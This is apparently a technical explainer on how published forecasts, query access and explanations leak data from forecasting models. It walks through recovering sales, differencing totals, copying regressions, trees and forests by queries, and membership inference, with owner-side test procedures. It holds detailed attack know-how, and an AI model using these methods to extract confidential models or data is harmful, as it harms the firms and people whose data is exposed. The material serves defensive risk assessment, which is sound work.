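The error is actual sales minus the forecast for that week. If the retailer forecast 110 units and sold 150, the error is 40 and the next forecast is 120. An outsider who overlooks the error term works out sales of 125. But someone who knows the equation and kept last week's release can replace the error with "sales − 110" and get the correct figure of 150. The error term therefore hides sales mainly from people who see only one release.

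Manual changes to forecasts also distort the sales figures that an outsider recovers from them. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) notes that forecasters use judgement when they lack data or know something that the data doesn't capture. If a planner adds 10 units to a published smoothing forecast with α at 0.3, the recovered sales figure is about 33 units too high. If the planner leaves the model unchanged, the next recovered figure is about 23 units too low. A careful outsider may notice the jump and the drop.

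The same algebra applies to a retailer's orders, which a manufacturer sees even if the retailer publishes no forecasts. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (Caldentey, Giloni and colleagues, 2026) models each order as a weighted sum of current and past demand. Suppose an order equals 0.6 × this week's demand + 0.4 × last week's. The manufacturer can guess one week's demand, then use the orders to calculate demand in each later week. If the guess is 30 units off, the error shrinks by a third every week and is below one unit after nine weeks. Statisticians call an ordering rule invertible when the error from the initial guess dies out in this way.

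If the retailer swaps the two weights, the error grows by half every week. This hides the newest demand only until more orders arrive. The manufacturer can then start from a guess at a recent week's demand and work backwards, and the error shrinks by a third with each earlier week.

Caldentey and colleagues recommend an invertible rule that spreads each unit of demand over several periods. They see its invertibility as an advantage because the manufacturer can plan better without formal data sharing. A retailer that considers its demand confidential would see the same property as a leak.

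### What interval widths reveal

Many releases include a range around each forecast, and the widths can reveal parameters that the forecasts alone don't. For simple smoothing, OriginLab's *Algorithm for Single Exponential Smoothing* gives this formula for the variance of the forecast error f weeks ahead:

variance at f weeks = variance at one week × [1 + (f − 1) × α²]

Suppose the range is ±20 units one week ahead and ±23.3 five weeks ahead. The width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so (23.3 / 20)² = 1 + 4α², which gives an α of about 0.3. The outsider no longer needs a known sales figure to work out α. Even if the retailer rounds 23.3 to 23, the outsider gets an α of 0.28 and recovers sales of 121 instead of 120.

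For an autoregression with one lag, the forecast error variance two weeks ahead is (1 + coefficient²) times the variance one week ahead. Ranges of ±20 and ±25.6 therefore give a coefficient of 0.8, and two forecasts are then enough to find the mean and the last observation. These calculations work only if the software derives the ranges from the model, rather than a planner setting them by hand.

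The width of the forecast range also shows how unpredictable sales are. A 95% range of ±20 units means the model's errors have a standard deviation of about 10 units.

### Subtracting one total from another

Publishing only totals can still expose a large customer. Suppose an electricity supplier has only one manufacturer among its business customers, and publishes one forecast for all of them and another that leaves out manufacturers. Anyone can then estimate the forecast for that manufacturer by subtracting the second from the first.

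| Forecast (MWh) | Last week's release | This week's release |
|---|---|---|
| All business customers | 900 | 936 |
| All except manufacturers | 800 | 830 |
| Difference | 100 | 106 |

The difference is the forecast for the one factory. If the supplier smooths both totals with an α of 0.3, the factory used 120 MWh last week.

Published totals can reveal one member's consumption even when every group meets a minimum size. Schneider and Lee mention California's "15/15" rule, which requires suppliers to combine household energy data into groups of at least 15. If a supplier publishes a total for 16 households and another for 15 of them, the difference is the sixteenth household's use. Members of a group can also subtract their own figures from the total, so when two factories account for nearly all of it, each can estimate the other's consumption.

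A change in the total over time can also reveal how much one customer uses. The survey *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes an attack that infers a person's meter readings from knowledge of when they are present or absent. Similarly, if a factory closes for a week, the drop in the regional total is roughly what the factory normally uses. Ordinary variation in other customers' usage makes the estimate less accurate, so this works best for a customer that makes up a large part of the total.

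### Working out who is in a total

*Membership Inference Attacks on Aggregated Time Series with Linear Programming* (Voyez, Allard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a published total of household readings reveals which households it covers. This matters if the total comes with a sensitive label, such as an income group. The attacker already has the raw readings of a larger population, perhaps from a data breach, but doesn't know which of those households are in the total.

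Take four households and a published total for two of them:

| Household | Hour 1 | Hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| Published total | 6 | 9 |

In the first hour, A + C and B + D both add up to 6. In the second hour, only A + C adds up to 9. Every extra time point rules out more combinations, and a solver can run this search for thousands of households.

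In tests on populations of 4,500 Irish or London households, the attack needed roughly twice as many time points as there were households in the total, for totals covering up to a quarter of the population. Half-hourly data reaches that number quickly. One test used a total of 225 households and 900 time points, or about 19 days of data. In the most ambiguous case Voyez and colleagues examined, the solver found three possible answers, and 224 households appeared in all of them.

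Weekly forecasts are much safer from this attack. Attacking a total for 1,000 customers would require about 2,000 time points, or 38 years of weekly figures. The attack also requires exact totals, and those recovered from rounded forecasts are approximate. Voyez and colleagues leave approximate data to future work.

Other attacks need less data about the population. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) tests whether a person contributed to published counts of visitors at different places and times. Voyez and colleagues explain that the attacker needs only partial knowledge of that person's movements but can't reconstruct the whole group. Johansson and colleagues distinguish attacks on published totals from membership tests on a forecasting model.

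Researchers have paid less attention to releases of only a few numbers. According to *DeSIA* (2025), most work on fixed published statistics has aimed to reconstruct whole datasets. One leading method, from the US Census Bureau, also treats the published figures as constraints for a solver.

### Summaries and intermediate results

Owners sometimes release a summary of a series instead of the series itself, such as a matrix profile, which lists each short stretch's distance from its closest match. This may not protect the original values. The 2026 reconstruction that Vidal and Ferry report makes it unsafe to rely on the argument in *PMP* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) that those values are very difficult to recover. *PMP* argued that the calculation first rescales every stretch, so infinitely many series could fit the same profile. Rescaling still hides the units, since doubling every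 sales figure leaves such a profile unchanged. An outsider would therefore need a couple of known figures to turn a reconstructed shape into sales.

Zhang and colleagues also found a leak that doesn't require reconstruction. A matrix profile usually records the position of each closest match. When a long pattern occurs twice, such as two dishwasher cycles in a household's electricity use, the matches for one cycle move steadily through the other. Zhang and colleagues hid long patterns in artificial series of 10,000 points and released profiles based on stretches of 100 points. When the long patterns overlapped with shorter repeated ones, the attacks located the long patterns at least 70% of the time. Altering the recorded positions cut the success rate to at most 21%, and users could still find the short patterns about 88% of the time.

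*Time Series Synthesis Using the Matrix Profile for Anonymization* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) proposes releasing an artificial series that preserves the matrix profile but not the original values. However, anyone can calculate the profile from the artificial series. If that profile is close enough to the original one for a reconstruction to work, the artificial series gives little protection.

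Companies that build a forecasting model together can leak data through the intermediate results they exchange. *A Critical Overview of Privacy-Preserving Approaches for Collaborative Forecasting* (2020) discusses a common method in which each company keeps its own data but repeatedly shares intermediate results. After several rounds, a curious competitor may have enough equations to solve for another company's data.

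### A test for the owner

The most direct check is to try to recover last week's figure from this week's release.

1. Collect the past year's releases exactly as outsiders saw them, with any rounding, manual changes and ranges. Add any sales figures or totals that were public at the time.
2. Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the model to estimate its parameters from this material alone.
3. Recover each week's sales and record the errors.
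4. Compare them with the errors of a baseline guess. The old forecast is a good choice, because outsiders had it before the new release.
5. Repeat the recovery with the true parameters, which a former employee or a supplier may know.
6. If the release includes several totals, subtract each from the others and look for differences that cover only one or a few customers.

If the recovered figures are off by 3 units on average and the old forecasts were off by 20, the releases reveal most of what was unexpected about each week. How much that matters depends partly on how long the figures stay sensitive.

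A failed recovery at step 3 offers little reassurance if step 5 succeeds. In the first example, someone who assumes an α of 0.1 recovers sales of 160 units when the true figure is 120, which is a worse estimate than the old forecast of 100. A single sales figure made public later would let them correct α and recover sales for every week for which they had kept the forecasts.

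## Copying a model by querying it

A supplier who can query the retailer's planning tool can try any price immediately, whereas an outsider who reads published forecasts has to wait for the next release and sees only the prices and promotions the owner chose to cover. A few queries are enough to copy the retailer's equation, but copying a decision tree can take thousands. Researchers have made exact copies of large forests of decision trees only when the service also explained its outputs.

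### Solving for the coefficients

A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, which are one coefficient per input and the constant. Each query supplies one equation, so d + 1 independent queries determine the model. The retailer's model has two inputs and therefore takes three queries:

| Price | Promotion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | No | 600 |
| $6 | No | 300 |
| $4 | Yes | 900 |

1. The first two queries differ only in price. The forecast falls by 300 when the price rises by $2, so the price coefficient is −150.
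2. The first and third differ only in promotion, so a promotion adds 300.
3. The constant is whatever is left over: 600 + 150 × 4 = 1,200.

The queries are independent if none of the answers can be calculated from the others. Queries at $4, $5 and $6 without a promotion are not independent, because the outsider can calculate the third answer, 300, from the first two, 600 and 450. These queries also don't show what a promotion does.

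Exponential smoothing can be even easier to copy if users enter their own sales history. An outsider types in 100 units for many weeks and then 120 for the latest week. If the tool forecasts 106, α is 6 / 20 = 0.3. Some tools re-estimate α for each history, so the outsider learns only the α that suits the invented series. A vendor's autoregression with fixed coefficients is easy to copy in the same way. Given a history of zeros, the tool forecasts the constant. Changing one of the zeros to 100 adds 100 times that week's coefficient to the forecast.

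The size of the training data does not affect the number of queries needed to copy a model. A model with three coefficients takes three queries, whether the owner fitted it to three years of records or thirty.

### What rounding changes

If the tool rounds its forecasts to the nearest 50 units, each answer can be off by up to 25, and the difference between two answers by up to 50. The outsider estimates the price coefficient by dividing that difference by the gap between the two prices, so a wider gap reduces the error. The estimate can be wrong by up to 50 / 2 = 25 with prices of $4 and $6, but by up to 50 / 6, or about 8, with prices of $1 and $7.

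These are worst cases. The retailer's forecasts at those prices are already multiples of 50, so rounding wouldn't change them at all. Suppose a second product follows the equation 1,190 − 138 × price:

| Prices tried | Exact forecasts | Rounded forecasts | Estimated coefficient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 and $6 | 638 and 362 | 650 and 350 | −150 | 12 |
| $1 and $7 | 1,052 and 224 | 1,050 and 200 | −141.7 | 3.7 |

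Extreme prices help only if the tool accepts them and the model is still linear at those prices. If the tool accepts only prices from $3.50 to $5, the error can reach 33.

With more queries, the outsider can get around the rounding by finding prices at which the rounded answer changes. In the retailer's tool, the answer drops from 600 to 550 when the exact forecast passes 575, at a price of about $4.17. It drops from 300 to 250 when the exact forecast passes 275, at about $6.17. By repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, the outsider can find each of these prices to the nearest cent with about eight queries. The exact forecast falls by 300 between the two prices, so the price coefficient is within one unit of −150. Rounding this coarse would annoy every honest user, but an outsider can undo it with about 15 queries.

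*Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing* (2020) proposes that the service instead alter the user's inputs before calculating the forecast. In a linear regression, this makes the copied slope systematically wrong, so extra queries don't correct it. On average, the copy still matches the forecasts the tool shows, so the method hides the true price response better than it hides the forecasts.

### The 2016 attacks on commercial services

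Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that equation solving works on real prediction services. Their main target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as whether a customer will buy. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, as linear regression does, and then converts the sum to a probability:

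probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

Anyone who sees the probability can reverse this step, because the sum equals ln(probability / (1 − probability)). A probability of 0.8, for example, means the sum is 1.39. Each query therefore gives a linear equation again, and d + 1 queries are enough. In local tests on models with two possible outcomes, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked two live services, Amazon and BigML:

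| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression on handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression on census incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree on credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree on a survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies gave the same answer as the original on every tested input. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so the experiment shows that the services allowed copying, not that anyone had stolen a customer's model. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so the two copies made there cost 7 and 15 cents.

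The income model took more queries because Amazon first divided each numerical input into bands that held equal numbers of training records, then fitted a separate coefficient for each band. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bands by searching for the input values at which the output jumped. These edges also reveal how the training data were distributed. If the retailer's tool divided prices into four such bands, the three edges would be the quartiles of its past prices.

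Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack, and rounding to two or three weakened it but didn't stop it. When the service returned only yes or no, an older method could still copy the linear models, but it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the attack that used probabilities. The owner of a forecasting model can't switch to yes/no answers, because users need the numerical forecast. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a numerical prediction gives an attacker more information per query than a class label does.

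Equation solving still works on linear models. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it usually takes one to four queries per parameter. Experiments with general-purpose attacks can make these models look safer than they are. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) queried classifiers up to 1,000 times and trained a model of the same type on the answers. For a logistic regression that chose among 17 crops from seven measurements, the copy agreed with the original 91.6% of the time. That model has 17 × 8 = 136 coefficients, and in the 2016 tests one query per coefficient was enough to copy this kind of model perfectly. The number of coefficients is therefore a better guide to how easily a linear model can be copied than the success rate of an attack that ignores the model's structure.

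### Copying a decision tree

A tree's forecast is constant within each leaf and jumps at the thresholds between leaves. Tramèr and colleagues devised a method for trees that locates these jumps. The outsider starts from any set of input values, notes the forecast and then varies one value at a time. When the forecast changes, the outsider repeatedly halves the interval containing the change until the estimate of the threshold is precise enough. Each new forecast marks another leaf, and the search starts again from there.

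The retailer's tree has five leaves and forecasts 612, 518 or 447 units without a promotion and 905 or 760 with one. Without a promotion, an outsider who queries prices of $4.00, $4.50 and $5.00 gets the three different forecasts, and can then find the thresholds at $4.25 and $4.75 with about six more queries each. With a promotion, the outsider needs two queries to get the two forecasts and about seven more to find the threshold at $4.50. Copying the tree takes about 24 queries, compared with three for the equation. Since each leaf in this tree holds a single week, the outsider also learns the exact sales of all five training weeks.

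The method relies on different leaves giving different outputs. They usually do in a regression tree, which predicts a quantity, because two leaves rarely have exactly the same average. Leaves in a classification tree share outputs more often. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classification tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinguishable outputs, and the basic method's copy agreed with it on 92% of realistic inputs.

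Ten years later, *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) tested the same query-only attack on larger trees. The table combines the regression trees from both papers.

| Regression tree | Inputs | Leaves | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cover (2016) | 13 | 49 | 5,966 | Matched on all tested inputs |
| Bitcoin price (2016) | 7 | 155 | 31,956 | Matched on all tested inputs |
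| Appliances (2026) | 25 | 158 | 28,088 | Matched on all tested inputs |
| CT slices (2026) | 144 | 235 | – | Failed within the time limit |

The number of queries for each of the three successful copies was within a factor of three of ten times the number of inputs times the number of leaves. This rule of thumb is based on only three cases, but it makes sense because the search tests every input at every leaf and needs about ten halvings to locate a threshold to one part in a thousand. For the CT tree, the rule gives about 340,000 queries.

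Sander and colleagues allowed an hour per run, and their best query-only copy of the CT tree matched it on just 3% of inputs. They conclude that copying larger regression trees effectively requires a side channel, meaning information that leaks from the hardware running the model. Their own side-channel attack copied the Appliances tree with 4,090 queries and the CT tree with 20,632, but it requires control of the computer that hosts the model, which a supplier with a login doesn't have. Copying the CT tree from its outputs alone is slow, though an outsider with more time and no query limit might still manage it.

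Some services make copying easier by accepting queries with blank inputs. When a query reaches a split on a missing input, the service returns the average at that point, so the outsider can map the tree from the top down. This cut the number of queries needed to copy the two 2016 regression trees to 1,788 and 7,390.

Copying a model that stores past records can also reveal those records. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a classifier of handwritten digits that stored 20 training images. They solved for the unknowns in the classifier's equations and recovered images that revealed individual training examples. They didn't test Gaussian process or nearest-neighbour forecasts, which also use stored records.

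### Forests and the help that explanations give

An outsider can copy a model with few inputs by recording its forecast for every possible input. The retailer's tool has 301 possible prices between $3.00 and $6.00, each with or without a promotion, so recording 602 forecasts produces a perfect copy over that range, whatever kind of model is behind them. This works even if the model is a forest, where an outsider sees only the average and never the output of a single tree. Sander and colleagues report that people commonly treat hiding the individual trees as a practical protection against copying, but an outsider who wants only the forecasts doesn't need to separate the trees.

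Extra inputs soon make a full list impractical. If the forecast also depends on the week of the year, the list has 31,304 entries. Adding last week's sales, which could be anything from 0 to 999 units, brings it to about 31 million.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, found a much shorter route that uses counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would change the result, such as "the bank would have approved this loan if the income had been $2,000 higher". Their algorithm works as follows:

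1. Take the whole range of possible inputs as one box, and query the point at its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest point inside the box that has a different result. This point lies on one of the model's thresholds.
3. Cut the box in two at that threshold, and repeat the steps for each half.
4. If a box contains no different result, record its result and move on.

The copy is a single tree that gives the same result as the forest for every possible input. On records of criminal offenders, the algorithm took about 74 queries for a forest of five trees with 487 nodes, and about 130 for a forest of 100 trees with 6,855 nodes. The number of queries grows slowly because large forests contain a lot of redundancy.

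The offender data has only five inputs, three of them yes/no, so these counts are close to a best case. By the paper's worst-case formula, two inputs with ten thresholds each require up to 241 queries, and four such inputs require up to 29,281. The algorithm also needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within a box the user chooses, which Magara and colleagues say deployed services rarely offer. Other methods can learn from ordinary counterfactuals, and on the same offender data their copies agreed with the forests on 98–100% of inputs after 3,000 queries.

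Khouna and colleagues tested only classifiers, but a forecasting tool allows similar queries if it can answer questions such as "what price would bring sales to 750 units?" For a linear model, each answer gives one more equation. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a linear classifier can be even more exposed, because one suitable pair of queries can reveal its whole boundary if the service measures distance in a smooth way. For a forecasting forest, answers to questions like the one about price would locate thresholds, but the forest has many more output levels to map than a yes/no classifier. Even an exact copy of the outputs wouldn't contain the number of training records in each leaf, so the attack that rebuilds training data from a forest's file would still need the file.

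Many tools offer a different kind of explanation, which divides each forecast among the inputs. SHAP is a common method for this. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, the amount it assigns to an input is the coefficient × (the input's value − its average in the reference data, usually the training data). Suppose the retailer's average price was $4.50, with promotions in 20% of weeks:

| Query | Average forecast | Due to price | Due to promotion | Forecast |
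|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4, no promotion | 585 | +75 | −60 | 600 |
| $6, promotion | 585 | −225 | +240 | 600 |

The amount due to price falls by 300 units when the price rises by $2, so the price coefficient is −150. The amount due to promotion rises by 300, which is the promotion coefficient. Two explained forecasts are enough here however many inputs the model has, provided every input differs between them. Without explanations, a regression with 20 inputs would take 21 queries. The explanations also reveal the inputs' averages, which the forecasts alone would not. A price of $4 adds 75 units, so the average price must have been $4.50. A week without a promotion loses 60 units out of a promotion effect of 300, so promotions ran in 20% of weeks.

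Research on classifiers is mixed on how much explanations help an attacker. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that explanations reduced the number of queries an attack needed. Magara and colleagues found no overall benefit from knowing which inputs mattered most. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, choosing inputs by their SHAP ranking instead of at random lowered the copy's agreement with the original by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Their test used only the ranking, not the amount each input contributed, and a linear model is revealed by those amounts. A tool that lists the three most important inputs reveals far less than one that shows "promotion: +240 units".

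### What is different about forecasting models

Forecasting tools often fill in some inputs themselves, such as last week's sales. Suppose the retailer uses this model:

forecast = 600 + 0.5 × last week's sales − 75 × price + 150 × promotion

The supplier can set only the price and the promotion. Last week's sales stay fixed during the session, so the supplier can still work out the price coefficient of −75 and the promotion coefficient of 150 exactly from three queries. At $4 with no promotion, the forecast is 600, so the constant and the contribution from last week's sales add up to 600 + 75 × 4 = 900. To separate them, the supplier needs another week and both sales figures. If sales were 600 in the first week and 640 in the second, the total rises from 900 to 920. The coefficient on last week's sales is therefore 20 / 40 = 0.5, and the constant is 900 − 0.5 × 600 = 600. After that, the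 supplier can work out the latest sales from one query each week. For example, a forecast of 590 at $4 without a promotion means that the retailer sold 580 units.

Inputs that the outsider can't set therefore slow the copying of one part of the model but don't protect the rest. In a daily model with seven past values and a constant, that part has eight unknowns. If the tool shows only the next day's forecast, the outsider needs about eight days of forecasts and the sales figures used to make them.

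The outsider also may not know how the tool transforms its inputs. Suppose a product sells 600 units at $4 and 300 at $6. If sales fall in a straight line, the forecast at $5 is 450. If each 1% rise in price cuts sales by a constant percentage, it is about 410. One query at $5 distinguishes the two models, and in the second case taking logarithms of price and sales makes the equation linear again. Tramèr and colleagues took the same approach to Amazon's undocumented settings, guessing how the service worked, building a copy from that guess and checking whether it matched. Changes of scale don't matter, because a model fitted to prices in cents has a coefficient 100 times smaller.

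Regular refitting makes it harder to copy a model slowly. Suppose a supplier queries $4 on Friday and gets 600, the retailer refits the model over the weekend, and all forecasts fall by 20 units. On Monday, a query at $6 returns 280, and the supplier calculates a price coefficient of −160 instead of −150. Someone who makes all three queries in one sitting avoids the problem. Copying a tree with 30,000 queries at 1,000 a day takes a month, so weekly refits would leave the outsider with pieces of four or five different trees.

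Without query access, an outsider can still regress published forecasts on public prices and promotions. A few releases are enough to recover the model only if it has no other inputs, the published numbers are exact and the prices vary enough. Retailers often cut the price and run a promotion together. If every promotion comes with a cut from $4 to $3.50, the forecast always rises by 375 units, and the outsider cannot tell from any number of releases that 75 of those units come from the price cut. With query access, the supplier can enter $3.50 without a promotion and see the effect of the price alone.

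Hidden inputs act as noise, which slows this route further. Suppose they typically move the forecast by 30 units and are unrelated to the price, which typically varies by 25 cents around its average. After a year of weekly releases, the standard error of the price coefficient is 30 / (0.25 × √52), or about 17 units. After three years it is still about 10.

Some outsiders can build a useful substitute for a model without seeing its forecasts. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an attacker without query access trained a substitute on historical data with the same inputs as the real electricity forecasting model. The substitute behaved similarly enough that false temperature readings designed to mislead it also misled the real model. An outsider with good data may therefore gain little from copying the model.

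An early experiment on neural-network forecasts has the same complication. In *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) trained a model on ten months of air-quality readings, and it explained 89.9% of the variation in new data. A copy built from three months of readings plus queries explained 87.2%. The attacker already held real readings from the period, so the queries account for only part of that accuracy, and for one of the three-month periods the queries didn't help.

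### Estimating the cost and quality of a copy

The table shows how long each number of queries would take. The third column gives the time at 0.1 seconds per query, roughly what Tramèr and colleagues measured at Amazon, and the last gives the time under a limit of 100 queries a day.

| Model | Queries | No limit | 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's equation | 3 | Under a second | 1 day |
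| Regression with 20 inputs | 21 | 2 seconds | 1 day |
| Regression tree, 49 leaves | 5,966 | 10 minutes | 60 days |
| Regression tree, 158 leaves | 28,088 | 47 minutes | 281 days |

A daily query limit therefore does almost nothing to protect a regression, but it can make copying a tree take longer than the tree stays in use. Charging for queries has a similar effect. At one cent per query, copying the 20-input regression costs 21 cents and copying the larger tree costs about $281.

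The estimate should cover an attack's effectiveness as well as its efficiency, both of which Oliynyk and colleagues use to compare attacks. For a forecasting model, effectiveness means how closely the copy's forecasts follow the original's. The measured agreement can depend heavily on the test inputs. In the 2016 experiments, one copied tree, a spam filter, agreed with the original on 100% of inputs drawn at random from the whole range, but on only 87% of realistic emails.

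The answer also depends on what the outsider wants from the copy. The two rounded copies of the second product show this:

| Price | Original | Copy from $4 and $6 | Copy from $1 and $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 638 | 650 | 625 |
| $4.50 | 569 | 575 | 554 |
| $5.00 | 500 | 500 | 483 |
| Average gap | – | 6 | 15 |

The copy from extreme prices has the better price coefficient, so a rival who wants to know how shoppers respond to price would prefer it. But it gives worse forecasts at the prices the retailer charges, so a rival who wants the forecasts would prefer the other copy.

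An owner can estimate the risk to a real model as follows:

1. List the inputs that a user can set, their permitted ranges and any that the tool fills in. Note whether the tool rounds forecasts, accepts blank inputs, explains its forecasts or finds the price for a sales target.
2. Estimate the number of queries. For a linear model, use the number of inputs plus one, and add a few to check the form of the equation. For a single tree, multiply inputs by leaves by ten. For any model with few inputs, also count the possible combinations and use the lower figure.
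3. Divide by the number of queries one user can make per day, allowing for users who can open several accounts. Compare the result with the time between refits. For inputs the tool fills in, allow about one forecasting period per unknown.
4. Multiply the number of queries by the current price per query, and add the cost of a few hours or days of an analyst's time.
5. Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the model to build a copy through the normal user interface, within that budget.
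6. Run the copy and the original on at least 50 realistic sets of inputs that the colleague didn't query, such as the prices and promotions of recent weeks. Record the average gap between the two forecasts, and compare the coefficients separately.
7. Compare that gap with the original's usual forecast error. If the copy differs by 6 units and the original typically misses actual sales by 40, the copy is practically as good.
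8. Have the colleague build a second model from public data alone and measure its gap in the same way. Only the improvement over this baseline comes from query access, and it is the figure to use when deciding whether a copy would be worth having.

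## Testing whether a person's or firm's records were used in training

A copied model shows how its owner forecasts, but some outsiders want to know whose data the owner used to train it. Membership inference tries to find this out. For many simple forecasting models, this information is already public.

### When membership is a secret

A membership test on a local model of one known firm, such as the retailer's equation, can't reveal whose records were used, because that is already known, however badly the model overfits. The training weeks are also easy to guess, since most owners use every week up to the latest refit.

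Membership in some global models is not secret either. If an electricity supplier trains one model on all its customers, anyone who knows that a household is a customer also knows that its records were used. Membership is worth testing only when the owner selected the participants and being selected reveals something about them. For example, membership in a model trained on households that receive hardship support would reveal that a household is short of money, and testing membership in a software vendor's pooled model could reveal the vendor's client list.

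There are rare exceptions among local models. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital that fits a curve to one patient's blood glucose, measured at irregular visits. An outsider who already knows the patient's identity may want to know whether the patient visited on a particular day. The same could apply to a machine's maintenance dates or a firm's unannounced deliveries, if the model uses only the days when they happened.

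### The threshold test

The simplest membership test classifies a record as part of the training data if the model's error on it is small. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, calculated how well this test can perform when errors are normally distributed around zero. They measured its success by the advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

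Let r be the typical error on new data divided by the typical error on training data, with both measured as standard deviations. Their Theorem 3 gives the advantage:

advantage = erf(r × √[ln r / (r² − 1)]) − erf(√[ln r / (r² − 1)])

Here erf is the error function, a standard function that gives the share of a normal distribution lying within a certain distance of its centre. The formula comes from comparing two bell curves, a narrow one for members' errors and a wider one for non-members' errors. Near zero the narrow curve is higher, so a small error is more likely to come from a member. The best cut-off is where the curves cross:

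cut-off = new-data error × √[2 ln r / (r² − 1)]

Suppose a vendor's model typically misses by 40 units on its training data and by 49 on new data, so r is about 1.22. The test labels a week a member if the model misses that week's sales by less than the cut-off of 44 units. It correctly labels 73% of members but also labels 63% of non-members as members, an advantage of about 10 percentage points. If half the candidates are members, a record labelled a member has a 54% chance of being one.

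Owners often publish only one error figure. If it is the training error, an outsider can use it as the cut-off, which would reduce the advantage in this example by just 0.1 points.

### The size of the gap in simple models

When a regression is fitted by least squares, the usual method, the ratio depends mainly on the number of parameters p, including the constant, and the number of records n. Let σ² be the variance of the noise that no model could predict.

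1. Noise in the training data makes the coefficients slightly wrong. For a new record with similar inputs, this adds σ² × p/n to the error variance on average, giving σ² × (1 + p/n).
2. For a training record, the fit has already moved towards the record, noise included. This reduces the error variance by the same amount, to σ² × (1 − p/n).
3. The ratio of typical errors is therefore r = √[(1 + p/n) / (1 − p/n)].

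With 1,000 records and 10 parameters, r is 1.01, and the test labels 68.5% of members and 68.0% of non-members as members, an advantage of 0.5 percentage points. With 100 records and 20 parameters, r is 1.22, as in the vendor example, and the advantage is about 10 points. If the new records also have unfamiliar inputs, the advantage is closer to 11 points.

The same calculation works for a leaf of a decision tree. If the leaf averages ten records, each record has a weight of 1/10 in its own forecast, and this weight replaces p/n. The same is true of a nearest-neighbour model that averages ten past weeks.

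| Model | Weight of a record in its own forecast | Error ratio r | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 1,000 records, 10 parameters | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| The retailer's equation, 156 weeks, 3 parameters | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.9 |
| Tree with 10 records per leaf | 0.10 | 1.11 | 5 |
| The retailer's equation, 20 weeks, 3 parameters | 0.15 | 1.16 | 7 |
| Regression, 100 records, 20 parameters | 0.20 | 1.22 | 10 |
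| Tree with 2 records per leaf | 0.50 | 1.73 | 26 |
| Tree with 1 record per leaf, or one nearest neighbour | 1 | No limit | Close to 100 |

The advantage is about half the weight in the second column, for weights up to 0.5. The figures for trees are probably too low, because the software also chooses the splits to fit the training records.

Yeom and colleagues checked the theorem on real data with decision trees and ridge regression, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The models predicted warfarin doses for 4,819 patients, film ratings by 2,416 Netflix users and a measurement from the eye tissue of 120 rats. When the attacker knew both error sizes, the results agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only the training error, the membership test did much better than the formula predicts, because training errors clustered more tightly around zero than a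 normal distribution allows. For a model's owner, the formula is therefore an estimate that an attacker can exceed.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee protection if someone else controls the training software. Yeom and colleagues designed a training method that secretly adds artificial records to the data, so that an accomplice who knows the key can later check whether any given record was used in training. In image classifiers, the accomplice could identify almost every training image, and accuracy fell by at most 4.7 percentage points. They note that many kinds of model lack the capacity to store so much extra information. A three-coefficient regression certainly lacks it, but a large forest might have enough.

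### Why unusual records are more exposed

An average advantage of 1 point can hide a few records that are much easier to detect. In a regression, a record's weight in its own forecast is called its leverage, h. It is higher for records with unusual inputs, and its average over all records is p/n. A standard identity shows its effect:

error when the record is in training = (1 − h) × error when it is left out

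For this record, the ratio r is therefore 1 / (1 − h). One example is a regression of sales on price alone, fitted to 100 weeks in which the price averaged $4.50 with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The table shows three weeks, each of which the model would miss by 100 units if the owner fitted the model without that week.

| Price that week | Leverage | Error if left out | Error if in training | Advantage (percentage points) |
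|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 0.5 |
| $5.00 | 0.02 | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| $2.00 | 0.26 | 100 | 74 | 14 |

The clearance week at $2.00 has few similar weeks around it, so it pulls the fitted line towards itself. An indicator for a one-off event is the extreme case, because it gives the week of the event a leverage of 1.

Unusual inputs are only half of the explanation. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, show that in a regression with normally distributed inputs and noise, exposure also depends on how far the record lies from the true relationship. To a first approximation, including a record in training reduces its expected squared error by:

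2 × (distance from the true relationship)² × (unusualness of the inputs) / (n − p)

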